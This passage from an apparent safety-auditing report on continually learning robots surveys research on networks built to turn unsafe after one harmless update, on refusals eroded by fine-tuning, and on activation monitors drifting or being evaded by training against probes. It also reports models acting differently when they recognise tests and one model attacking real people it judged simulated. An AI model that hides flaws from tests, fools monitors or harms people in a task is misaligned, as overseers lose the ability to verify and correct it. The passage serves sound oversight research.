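A network may also gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks after long training on one task after another. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to perform old tasks. Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) that networks trained by standard methods on a long succession of tasks can end up learning no better than a shallow network. They remedied this by continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random values during training.

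Growth is another possible remedy. Xie argues that a network sized for the first data it sees may be permanently limited by that choice, and he reports that his growing networks kept their ability to learn over long sequences of tasks. The growing and elastic networks described earlier serve the same purpose.

Loss of plasticity matters for safety because makers rely on updates to correct faults. An auditor might accept a robot partly because its maker has shown that a few hours of retraining can remove an unsafe habit. Two years later, the same retraining may fail if the network has lost plasticity. A maker that retrains from the original snapshot each time, as RECAP does, should largely avoid this problem. A maker that continues from the latest weights would have to show periodically that the robot can still learn a correction. Resetting or adding units could restore that ability, but it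 would also introduce parts that no earlier audit has covered.

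## Can tests passed before switch-on vouch for the network that comes later?

In a behavioural test, examiners feed a network inputs, record its outputs and check them against a list of things it must never do. Researchers call this black-box evaluation, because nobody looks at the weights or activations. A theorem from 2026 shows that no number of these tests before switch-on can guarantee how the network will behave a month later, even if fine-tuning mostly reuses its existing machinery. How often ordinary training makes behaviour worse is a separate question, which researchers have studied much more in language models than in robots.

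### Static and post-update alignment

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, begin with two definitions. Let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), each consisting of an input and an output that the network must not give in response. For a language model, *x* might be a request for bomb-making instructions and *y* any answer that supplies them. For a robot, *x* might be a camera image of a hand between the gripper's fingers and *y* the command to close. A network *f_θ* is statically aligned if

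*f_θ*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every (*x*, *y*) in *O*

The second definition adds a set of training data *V* and one ordinary gradient step on these data, with step size (learning rate) α. A network has post-update alignment with respect to *V* if it avoids every pair in *O* after this step, whatever the value of α. A step size of zero leaves the network unchanged, so a network with post-update alignment is also statically aligned.

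"Aligned" here means only that the listed outputs never occur, so a robot that never moves would qualify. The second definition is stricter than it looks, since it allows absurdly large steps. Bakman and colleagues accept that a large step may make a network useless, but argue that it should not teach the network to do something it previously avoided.

Their theorem states that a network aligned before an update may not be aligned afterwards, and that no black-box evaluation can establish that it will be, even with unlimited queries. This holds for any non-empty *O* and *V*, apart from some degenerate cases. The update data can be entirely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden behaviour.

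### Identical outputs, different responses to training

The reason is that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Take a network with just two weights in a row:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x*

In one version both weights are 1, and in another *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1. The product is 1 in both, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and no tester could tell them apart.

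Both networks now train on a single example with input 1 and target 0.9, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.001. Both output 1, so the error is 0.1, and the slope of the loss for each weight is the error times the other weight. In the first network, both weights fall from 1 to 0.9999, and the output falls by about 0.0002. In the second, *w*₁ hardly moves, but *w*₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.099, and the output falls by about 0.010, fifty times as much. The fall is approximately the step size times the error times (*w*₁² + *w*₂²). This sum is 2 in the first network and 100.01 in the second, but testing outputs reveals only the product *w*₁*w*₂.

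In this example the second network merely learns faster. With two hidden units, the same training step can do something quite different in two networks with identical outputs. Suppose that a network sets the speed of a robot arm in metres per second. The input *x*₁ is 1 when the arm is in open space, and *x*₂ is 1 when a person is close. An ordinary network might compute *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = *x*₂ and add the two. A second network computes

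*h*₁ = *x*₁ − 10,000 · *x*₂

*h*₂ = 10,000 · *x*₂

speed = *h*₁ + 1.0001 · *h*₂

The large numbers cancel, so this network also gives a speed of *x*₁ + *x*₂ for every input, which is 1 in open space and 1 near a person. The maker now wants the arm to move slightly slower in open space and trains both networks for one step, with a target of 0.9 and a step size of 0.001 as before. In open space, both arms slow down by about 0.0003. Near a person, the ordinary network's speed stays at exactly 1. In the second network, however, the step has lowered the weight on *h*₁ from 1 to 0.9999, so the speed near a person is now

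0.9999 · (−10,000) + 1.0001 · 10,000 = 2

The arm moves twice as fast near people, although the training example had nothing to do with people and asked for a lower speed.

Bakman and colleagues' proof generalises this trick. They write the last layer of a network as a product of two matrices, *W*₂*W*₁, and insert an invertible matrix *A* together with its inverse:

*W*₂′ = *W*₂*A*, *W*₁′ = *A*⁻¹*W*₁

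Multiplied together, the new matrices give exactly the old layer. But a training step changes each matrix separately, by an amount that depends on the other one, so *A* does not cancel out of the result. For an input *x*₀ of the attacker's choice, the output after the step is approximately

*f*⁺(*x*₀) ≈ *f*(*x*₀) − α [ (*x̄*ᵀ*x*₀) *W*₂*SW*₂ᵀ + *x̄*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*S*⁻¹*W*₁*x*₀ ], with *S* = *AA*ᵀ

where *x̄* is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on it. Before the step, *S* has no effect on any output. After the step, a suitable *S* can bring the output for *x*₀ to any value, including a forbidden one. The construction needs at least two hidden units and some error on the update data, because a network that already gets every example exactly right would not change at all.

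A second theorem extends this to many forbidden outputs at once, and the number a network can hide grows in proportion to its number of hidden units. The team tested this on a language model with LoRA adapters of four sizes, training it to produce random strings of tokens only after an update and counting how many strings it could hide. The count rose roughly in proportion to the adapter's size. Larger networks can therefore hide more such outputs, and robot models with billions of weights are large enough to hide many.

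### One harmless update

The theorem shows only what is possible in principle, but Bakman and colleagues built real language models that behaved this way. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before one further training step and badly after it. That step used 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

One safety measure was AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The table shows the share of safe responses from the ordinary Llama model and from the deliberately fragile copy.

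| | Ordinary model | Fragile copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| After one step on the 32 Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| After one step on other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| After one step on Dolly, a similar collection | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| After one step on school mathematics | 0.975 | 0.923 |

An examiner who saw only the first row would have little reason to prefer one model to the other. A fragile copy built to become dishonest answered 55% of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6% afterwards. Another, built to reveal information it was supposed to have forgotten, revealed none of it before the update and all of it afterwards. Its general knowledge hardly changed, so a quick check that the updated model still worked would not have exposed the problem.

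Whether the failure appeared depended on the training data and the step size. Mathematics data mostly did not trigger it at the standard step size, but did when the step was ten times larger and the copy had been trained for that step. With a step ten times smaller, the method did not work, because the copy already failed the safety test before the update. Where the method did work, harmless training did not easily undo its effect. After 200 steps of such training, the fragile Llama's AdvBench score was still only 0.185 on the original Alpaca examples and 0.317 on the others.

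The main limitation is that the team deliberately trained the models to be fragile. They do not claim that this fragility arises naturally, though they think milder forms might, for example after many harmless updates. Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile copies also did not behave exactly like the ordinary models, so a sufficiently thorough test might have found a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model can include any known test in its training, and that large networks have ample capacity to memorise the right answers.

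The most likely source of such a trap in a robot is probably the supplier of its pre-trained network. A hostile supplier, or an intruder at an honest one, could prepare the network so that the robot maker's own fine-tuning triggers the fault. Restarting each round of training from the original snapshot, as Physical Intelligence does with RECAP, would not help, because that snapshot would already contain the trap.

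### What an auditor can still get from tests

The theorem establishes that every network that passes a behavioural test could have a twin that also passes and then fails after an update. It does not establish how common such networks are. An ordinary training run is very unlikely to produce weights that cancel as neatly as those in the robot-arm example, but an auditor who relies on this is using knowledge of how the network came about as well as the test results. Records of who trained the network, by what method and on what data therefore count as safety evidence.

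The auditor can also go beyond black-box testing. Anyone who read the weights of the second robot-arm network would notice the 10,000s, although a large network could presumably spread such an imbalance over many weights. The theorem doesn't apply to a mathematical proof that covers a whole region of weights either, because such a proof uses more than the network's outputs.

The simplest remedy is to test again after the update. The theorem doesn't rule out testing the new network for static alignment, and an auditor with a copy of the weights can apply a planned update to the copy and test it before the robot receives the update. Updates must then come in batches, since a robot that learns while it works has a different network by the time the tests finish.

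A trial update on the wrong data can also be falsely reassuring. An auditor who trained the fragile Llama on mathematics would have seen its safety score fall only from 0.954 to 0.923, and might have concluded that harmless training left it safe. So the trial has to use the data the robot will learn from, or very similar data.

### Ordinary training and the loss of refusals

Safety can also decline when nobody has planted anything. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that later training can weaken the refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that ten examples could be enough to compromise a model's safety, and that harmless data could also weaken it. Xie, Song and Luo found in 2025 that ten harmless examples could be enough if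 the model trained on them until it overfitted, meaning it fitted them too closely.

Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated matters, an effect they call emergent misalignment. A robot that learns one bad habit from careless demonstrations might similarly change how it behaves in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, but the finding comes from language models and may not apply to networks that mainly produce movements.

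Most of these studies looked at a single round of training. Bach and colleagues came closer to a system that keeps learning by training three language models on four subjects in succession: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. All the data were harmless. After each stage, they sent the model the AdvBench requests and counted how many produced unsafe responses. Over the four stages, the rate averaged 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1% before the first stage, and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 3.2%. For Qwen3-4B, it averaged 16.6%.

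The rates varied widely from one stage to the next and depended heavily on the order of the subjects. When the team trained Llama on random subsets of the same data, the average rate was 31.9% in the original order, 7.8% when the medical questions came before the mathematics, and 15.5% when reading comprehension came second and the mathematics last. An auditor who approved each dataset separately would therefore still not know how safe the model would be after learning from all of them.

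Tests of general ability would not have revealed the difference either. The team trained another version of Qwen2.5 only on selected examples, and it gave unsafe responses 10.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the other version. The two versions scored within two percentage points of each other on four common tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

The selection rule helps explain why safety declines. Bach and colleagues computed the gradient for each training example and kept the examples with medium-sized gradients. Those with the largest gradients damaged safety most, and they were mostly questions with very short answers, about 12 tokens on average. A model that usually gives long answers has to change a lot to match them, and it apparently loses some of its safety training in the process. Screening the data for dangerous content would not have caught these examples. Limiting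 the size of each training step helped much less than the selection rule, with unsafe responses still at 31.2%. The selection rule made training take about 50% longer, and the models were still clearly less safe than at the start.

Bach and colleagues interpret their results using an earlier finding by Peng and colleagues, who added random changes of increasing size to the weights of several language models. The models stayed about as safe as before up to a threshold, beyond which their safety collapsed abruptly, whereas their general ability declined gradually. If continual learning moves a network towards such a threshold, good test results after each of ten updates do not show how far away it is, and an eleventh update no larger than the others could cross it. An auditor should therefore not reduce testing merely because earlier updates went well.

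### Robots that become capable of harm

Current robot policies have few refusals that later changes to their networks could remove. The available measurements instead suggest that a robot can pass a safety test because it is not yet skilled enough to do damage.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) scores robot policies separately on completing a task and on breaking safety rules along the way. It tested several policies before and after fine-tuning them on demonstrations with safety annotations. In trials where the robot engaged with the task, violations became rarer for π0.5 (a Physical Intelligence model), the older π0, and SmolVLA. Across all trials, the share with a violation fell from 22.3% to 17.5% for π0.5, but rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. Before fine-tuning, the policies had often done nothing useful, and a trial in which the robot does nothing counts as safe.

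Violations can legitimately be counted per job or per day, but the two counts support different claims. After fine-tuning, a π0 robot was less likely to break a rule during any one job, but it did more jobs, so a person standing next to it for a day would probably have seen more violations. Auditors have to state which count they are using, and a low rate per job before switch-on is not very informative unless the tester also reports how often the robot attempted a job.

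Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *HazardArena* to distinguish robots that avoid dangerous tasks from robots that are too clumsy to complete them. They paired harmless and dangerous simulated tasks that require the same movements, such as placing a power bank on a tray and placing it on a stove. If a robot can do the harmless task, clumsiness alone is unlikely to explain why it doesn't do the dangerous one. The team fine-tuned four policies on only the harmless tasks. As training went on, the policies completed both kinds of task more often. By the end, one policy, π0, completed an average of 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

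Completed harm is also too narrow a measure. Chen and colleagues recorded whether the robot reached a point where the dangerous outcome was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. π0 got that far in 61% of the dangerous trials. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, the policy NORA completed the dangerous action slightly less often than another policy, VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but reached that point much more often (62% against 46%). A little more practice could turn many of those near misses into accidents, so an auditor of a learning robot should count them.

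The team repeated part of the experiment on a real Franka Panda arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless stand-ins for the hazards. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, π0 completed 46.0% of those tasks and 39.6% of the matched dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the figures were 89% and 82%. The team did not test the real arm before fine-tuning, so only the simulation shows the increase. Since the policies had no record of refusing dangerous instructions, the experiment shows that new skill extends to dangerous uses, but not that training destroyed a safeguard.

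Training can add a safeguard, however. When Chen and colleagues mixed in demonstrations of the robot backing away from dangerous tasks, the real arm's rate of dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and it did about as well as before on harmless tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures mostly involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby one object or another. The experiment did not test whether the safeguard would survive further rounds of ordinary training, and the language-model results cast doubt on that.

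An earlier test result may no longer describe a policy after fine-tuning. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers working with a real UR5 industrial arm fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open robot model, using LoRA adapters. Training loss was near zero, and accuracy in predicting actions was 100%. But the fine-tuned model's outputs differed markedly from the original model's on recorded examples that the researchers had used to check the original. Further tests found that the training figures depended only weakly on the camera image. This was one model and a training run without a separate validation set, so a more careful procedure might have avoided the problem. Repeating this check requires only a fixed set of recordings and no moving robot.

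The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) warns that heavy fine-tuning on a particular set of tasks can also make a policy less sensitive to spoken or written instructions. In a familiar scene, it performs the familiar movement regardless of what the user asked for. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this because their scenes look like those in the training data and the habitual movement is usually correct, so the developers built a separate test of instruction-following. For a safety audit, the obvious concern is that the robot might ignore a command such as "stop" or "leave the knife". Even if it obeyed such commands in tests before switch-on, they are worth testing again after every round of fine-tuning, in the scenes where the robot has practised most.

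### Networks that recognise a test

The most capable language models often recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that a test accurately shows what the network was like on that day. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns that models' awareness of being tested undermines tests as evidence and may become harder to detect as models improve.

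Anthropic has measured how often a suspicion of being tested affects what its own models do. For Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity and scored each transcript of an automated audit for signs that this suspicion had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

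In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This suggests that a model that recognises a test would look safer than it is.

During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model seems to think nothing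 is real.

If tests before switch-on cannot establish that the later network is safe, the natural fallback is to monitor the system while it works, but this is becoming harder too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that announcement, reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

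All of this evidence comes from language models acting as software agents. A policy that turns camera images into joint movements probably has no concept of an audit. A robot that acts on a large language model's plans could well recognize one, because a test bench with calibration marks and a supervisor holding an emergency stop looks quite different from a kitchen or another place where the robot would work.

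Continual learning could produce a similar effect even if the robot never reasons about tests. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of its own work, including its safety tests, and people require more careful behaviour to mark a recording as a success during tests than on ordinary days. Training would then favour careful movements in surroundings that look like the test bench, and faster ones elsewhere. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this on a robot, but a maker can prevent it fairly easily by keeping test sessions out of the training data, and an auditor can vary where and when the tests take place.

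## Do tools that read a network's internals keep working as it changes?

An auditor who can read a network's activations has evidence beyond the robot's behaviour. If the activations show that the network has detected a hand near the gripper, a monitor can raise an alarm before the gripper closes. But engineers fit such a monitor to one snapshot of the network, and a later update can make it unreliable without any outward sign. In experiments on language models, fine-tuning sometimes left these monitors almost untouched and sometimes degraded about half of them. Usually the information was still in the network in an altered form, and a small repair recovered it.

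### How a probe works and how it fails

The simplest monitor of this kind is a probe. To fit one, an engineer collects a few hundred labelled inputs, say camera images with and without a hand near the gripper, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each image yields a list of numbers *x*, often several thousand long. A standard statistical method, usually logistic regression, then finds weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

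*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

is high for images with a hand and low for the others. (These weights belong to the probe, not to the network.) The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold, often zero. The engineer then freezes the probe, so *w*, *b* and the threshold stay the same from then on. Its AUC is the chance that a random image with a hand scores higher than a random image without one.

An update can make a frozen probe fail in two ways. The network may still register the hand but with a different pattern of activations, so that the probe measures the wrong thing. Or the network may no longer register the hand at all. An auditor can tell these apart by fitting a new probe to the updated network. If the new probe works, the information is still there in a different form. If it fails too, the information is gone, or at least a linear probe can't read it, and the old probe can't be repaired.

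### What a rotation costs

Think of each list of activations as a point in space. Images with a hand form one cloud of points and images without a hand form another, and the direction from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other separates the two classes. Fine-tuning often rotates this direction. Tsatsos works out what that costs a frozen probe in an idealised case, in which both clouds are round and equally wide. If their centres lie *d* standard deviations apart, then

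AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. After a rotation by an angle θ, the probe picks up only the part of the separation that still lies along its own direction, so *d* shrinks to *d* cos θ. The cosine is 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.09 at 85 degrees. With *d* = 2, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89 after a rotation of 30 degrees, to 0.76 after 60, and to 0.55, barely better than chance, after 85.

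Real clouds are not round, and a fitted probe seldom points exactly from one centre to the other, so the centres can move in directions that don't affect the score. In the four models fine-tuned on a stronger model's writing, Tsatsos found that the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule predicted. For four other models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, the rule's predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

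The rule also does not account for shifts in the scores, which may matter more for an alarm. Suppose that images with a hand score +2 on average and images without one score −2, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of zero. The alarm catches 98% of hands. If an update lowers every score by 3, the AUC stays at 0.998 because the order of the scores has not changed, but the alarm catches only 16% of hands. Tsatsos's results may show a shift in the opposite direction. At their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. On the fine-tuned models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. An auditor who checked only the AUC for telling these requests from truly harmful ones would miss this increase, because that AUC changed by at most 0.042.

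### Monitors after routine updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes across 12 kinds of update to two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were monitors for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted each of the four monitors at six layers, five times per layer on different parts of the data. Some of the updated versions did not exist for Gemma, so the test covered 2,520 combinations, or cells.

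Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits so that a network can run on cheaper hardware. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cells, depending on the method, and no probe dropped below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. The other seven updates, which trained an adapter on new data, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cells and made about 14% of the probes unusable. The worst results came from training an adapter on top of a quantised network. Merging the adapter into the network's weights made almost no difference.

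The monitors also differed a great deal from one another. The table pools all the updates, including quantisation. The last column, which is not Duan's, shows how large a rotation would lower each starting AUC by 0.05 under the cosine rule.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 | Rotation that would cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | 36° |
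| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | 38° |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | 45° |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | 50° |

The monitors rank in the same order in every column, so those that started out weaker may have failed more often partly because they had less separation to lose. That is probably not the only reason. Two of the seven adapters retrained how the model handles personal information, and Duan suspects that such narrow details also occupy directions that training easily displaces. But training on refusals did little harm to the refusal monitor, so the subject of an update does not reliably predict which monitors it will break.

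AUC can also understate the damage in use. An alarm that people are expected to obey needs a low false-alarm rate. With false alarms limited to 1%, the share of high-stakes cases the monitor caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points, while its AUC fell by only 0.014.

The 2,520 cells share two models and four datasets, so they are far from independent, and the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The contrast between quantisation and adapter training is clearer, because it appeared in both models. Duan also fitted new probes in 42 cells, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so at least in these cases the information had moved.

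### When training continues for longer

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, saw probes fail much faster while training small language models with at most 160 million weights. Probes fitted partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The new activations still contained the information, since applying an affine map (multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant) fully restored the old probes' performance. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, and the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions.

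Dingeto also produced cases in which the information did disappear. One training objective pulled the activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Newly trained probes then failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before.

In another experiment, Dingeto first trained a model with an extra objective that made it easy for probes to read whether certain words had appeared in the recent text. Newly trained probes achieved an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of training without the objective, they achieved only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps they scored close to what probes achieve on a model never trained with it. Applying the objective at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. A robot maker could use the same technique to keep information such as the positions of nearby people readable, but an auditor would have to check that every later update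 includes it.

### Why some probes survive

Tsatsos reports almost no loss under conditions that look harsher than Duan's. The separating direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the transferred probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts of the kind used to fit them. The difference between the studies may come mainly from the task. Tsatsos fitted every probe to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words also appear in harmless questions. Duan's refusal monitor used the same set and was the most stable of the four monitors in that study. The two studies therefore roughly agree on comparable material, and Tsatsos's result may not extend to personal information or to anything a robot needs to detect.

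The amount of training does not explain the difference, because the fine-tuned models in Tsatsos's study had learned from 800,000 examples, a heavier intervention than training a small adapter. The choice of layer could explain some of it, since Duan pooled six fixed layers while Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the fitting data. But when Tsatsos applied a simpler reader at every layer, the largest loss was still only 0.030.

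The two studies also probed activations at different positions in the text. Duan used the final token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos used plain text and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. The model prepares its answer at the final position, so adapter training may change activations there more than at earlier positions, and averaging would dampen such changes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

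Dingeto's models were smaller and still forming their representations, which probably explains their rapid drift. A robot that starts from a large pre-trained network should be closer to the conditions in the other two studies. These are guesses. Measuring the rotation can't replace testing the probe, because Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUC.

Testing every monitor after every update can take a lot of work. Duan therefore trained a program to predict which ones would fail, using only information available before the update. When an auditor can recheck only 30% of the cells, this program finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing. The auditor can use its predictions to decide which cells to recheck first, but they don't replace the measurement.

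### Repairing a probe without labels

Suppose that an engineer still has the old snapshot. The engineer runs the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new networks and records the pairs of activations *x* and *x*′. A program then finds the matrix *A* and constant *c* that minimise

Σ ‖*A x*′ + *c* − *x*‖²

From then on, the frozen probe receives *A x*′ + *c* instead of *x*′. The inputs need no labels, because the old network's activations serve as the target.

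Duan tried this kind of realignment on 216 cells. In 105, the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The results were better than this required, and the repaired privacy monitors reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different inputs, the method made the probes much worse, as expected. Dingeto needed about 7,000 pairs for the small models.

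The method assumes that the information survives and that a linear map can undo the change. It also assumes that the recordings cover the situations where the monitor has to work. If they show only ordinary kitchen scenes, they don't determine how the map should treat activations that arise when a child crawls under the table. The formula gives most weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the average error can be small even when the match is poor in the one direction that signals a rare hazard.

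Checking the repair therefore requires labels. A robot maker could keep a library of labelled recordings, including staged hazards, and replay it through each new snapshot. The maker pays for the labels only once, but the engineer needs separate recordings for fitting the map and testing the result. An outside auditor could hold back part of the library so that the maker cannot tune the repair to it. The test should count missed hazards and false alarms at the threshold the robot uses. Replaying the library, like repeating the behavioural tests, is feasible only when updates come in batches.

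### What new units do to a probe

Duan studied only updates that left the network's structure unchanged, and none of the other probe experiments described here added units to a working network. We can still work out some of the consequences. If a layer grows from 1,000 units to 1,010, a probe fitted to the original 1,000 has no weights for the new ten. An engineer can set these weights to zero, and the probe will give the same score as before if the new units have not yet affected the rest of the network. But as the new units train, they may take over part of the representation of a hand, and the probe will ignore their contribution.

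Realignment can compress the 1,010 numbers back into 1,000, but it maps them onto the old network's activations, so it can recover only what the old network already represented. If the robot has since learned to recognise hot surfaces, a monitor for them requires a new probe and new labels.

CLARE, which adds adapters as a robot learns new tasks, keeps the list the same length but chooses which adapter to use based on the input. One map may not suit every adapter, so an engineer might need a separate map for each and would have to check what happens when the system selects the wrong adapter. Inserting a whole layer can also shift the numbering, so that a monitor attached to "layer 12" may receive the activations of what used to be layer 11.

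### Sparse autoencoders across updates

A probe detects one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Chopra used to compare networks before and after fine-tuning, covers thousands of features at once and can rebuild the activations from the few that are active. People examine what activates each feature and give it a name, and an auditor would later rely on these names.

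Earlier results on reusing an autoencoder on a fine-tuned model are mixed. Tsatsos cites Kissane and colleagues, who found that an autoencoder trained on the original Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. But for an early Gemma model, the old autoencoder reconstructed the new activations poorly. Tsatsos also cites Galichin and colleagues, who found that old features remained relevant after fine-tuning but became active in different patterns. A feature's name can therefore become misleading even though the feature still exists.

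Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tracked autoencoders through five rounds of training in which each version of a model learned only from text written by the previous version. They used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and gave a second copy of each the same amount of training on ordinary text for comparison. The original autoencoder's fit to the self-trained model got progressively worse relative to its fit to the comparison copy. In Gemma, the early layer they examined hardly changed and the late layer changed most.

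Training the autoencoder further on the new activations almost closed the gap in reconstruction. In Pythia, however, it did not fully restore the usefulness of individual features. Probes that could use all the features worked about as well as in the comparison model, but probes limited to the best one or few did worse. The information had spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind.

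Gupte and colleagues explain with a simplified linear autoencoder why reconstruction can recover when the features do not. If *W* is the matrix that rebuilds the activations and *Q* is any rotation of the features, then

(*WQ*)(*WQ*)ᵀ = *WQQ*ᵀ*W*ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ

so the reconstruction is exactly the same. Suppose that one feature stands for a hand and another for a cup. After a rotation of 45 degrees, a hand activates both features at about 0.7 in size, and so does a cup, with one sign reversed. The two features together still distinguish a hand from a cup, but neither of them means "hand" any more. An auditor who updates an autoencoder therefore has to check the names again, and a good reconstruction score is not enough.

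Training a model only on its own output is an extreme case. After five rounds, perplexity on real text (higher means worse predictions) was 2.13 times that of the comparison copy for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. A robot that learns from its own attempts still receives real camera images, and usually human judgements of success, so its features should drift less from this cause. The Pythia and Gemma results also come from only one training run per lineage.

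### Training against a probe

A maker may be tempted to use a monitor's score in training, for instance by rewarding movements that don't set it off. The network may then learn to avoid the alarm without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments on this with language models. In the tests on harmful requests, researchers took two models that readily complied, one of which had been altered to remove its refusals, and trained them to produce activations that a probe would classify as harmless.

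When the probe was frozen, its penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together across the probe's threshold, as in the hand alarm example. A newly trained probe could still separate the two.

When the researchers instead refitted the probe after every training step, its direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the network changed, and harmful answers became much rarer. In a separate test, a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes fitted after training had an AUC within 0.03 of those fitted to the original models, so the training had not hidden the properties from a later auditor.

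The improvement in harmlessness was partly odd, because the models seldom refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. A robot that learned to satisfy a probe could similarly settle on movements that are neither dangerous nor useful. Training lasted 50 steps or fewer, so the effect of stronger or longer pressure is unknown. An auditor should ask whether any monitor's score influences training, including through the selection of training data, and should keep at least one probe's scores out of training entirely.

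### Monitors that read robot policies

Researchers have begun to fit similar monitors to vision-language-action models, mostly to predict whether an attempt will fail. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recordings of four such models controlling real SO-101 arms. They fitted each monitor to ten runs of one task, then switched without warning to another task and its separately fine-tuned policy. Monitors that were not updated had an average AUC of only 0.62 on the original task and 0.536 after the switch. Because the task and the weights changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the weights.

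Their remedy keeps most of the monitor fixed and refits only its last layer, *v*, after every run. In simplified form, the new layer minimises

Σ_k ρ^(*e*−*k*) · *E_k*(*v*) + *a* ‖*v* − *v*₀‖²

where *e* is the latest run and *E_k* is the monitor's average squared error in predicting how run *k* ended. A value of ρ below one makes old runs count for less, and *a* holds the layer close to its original version *v*₀ while outcomes are still few. This raised the AUC after the switch to 0.656. A monitor that started afresh, and was told exactly when the switch happened, reached 0.613. The update is cheap enough for a small onboard computer, but 0.656 is still too low for anyone to rely on the monitor alone.

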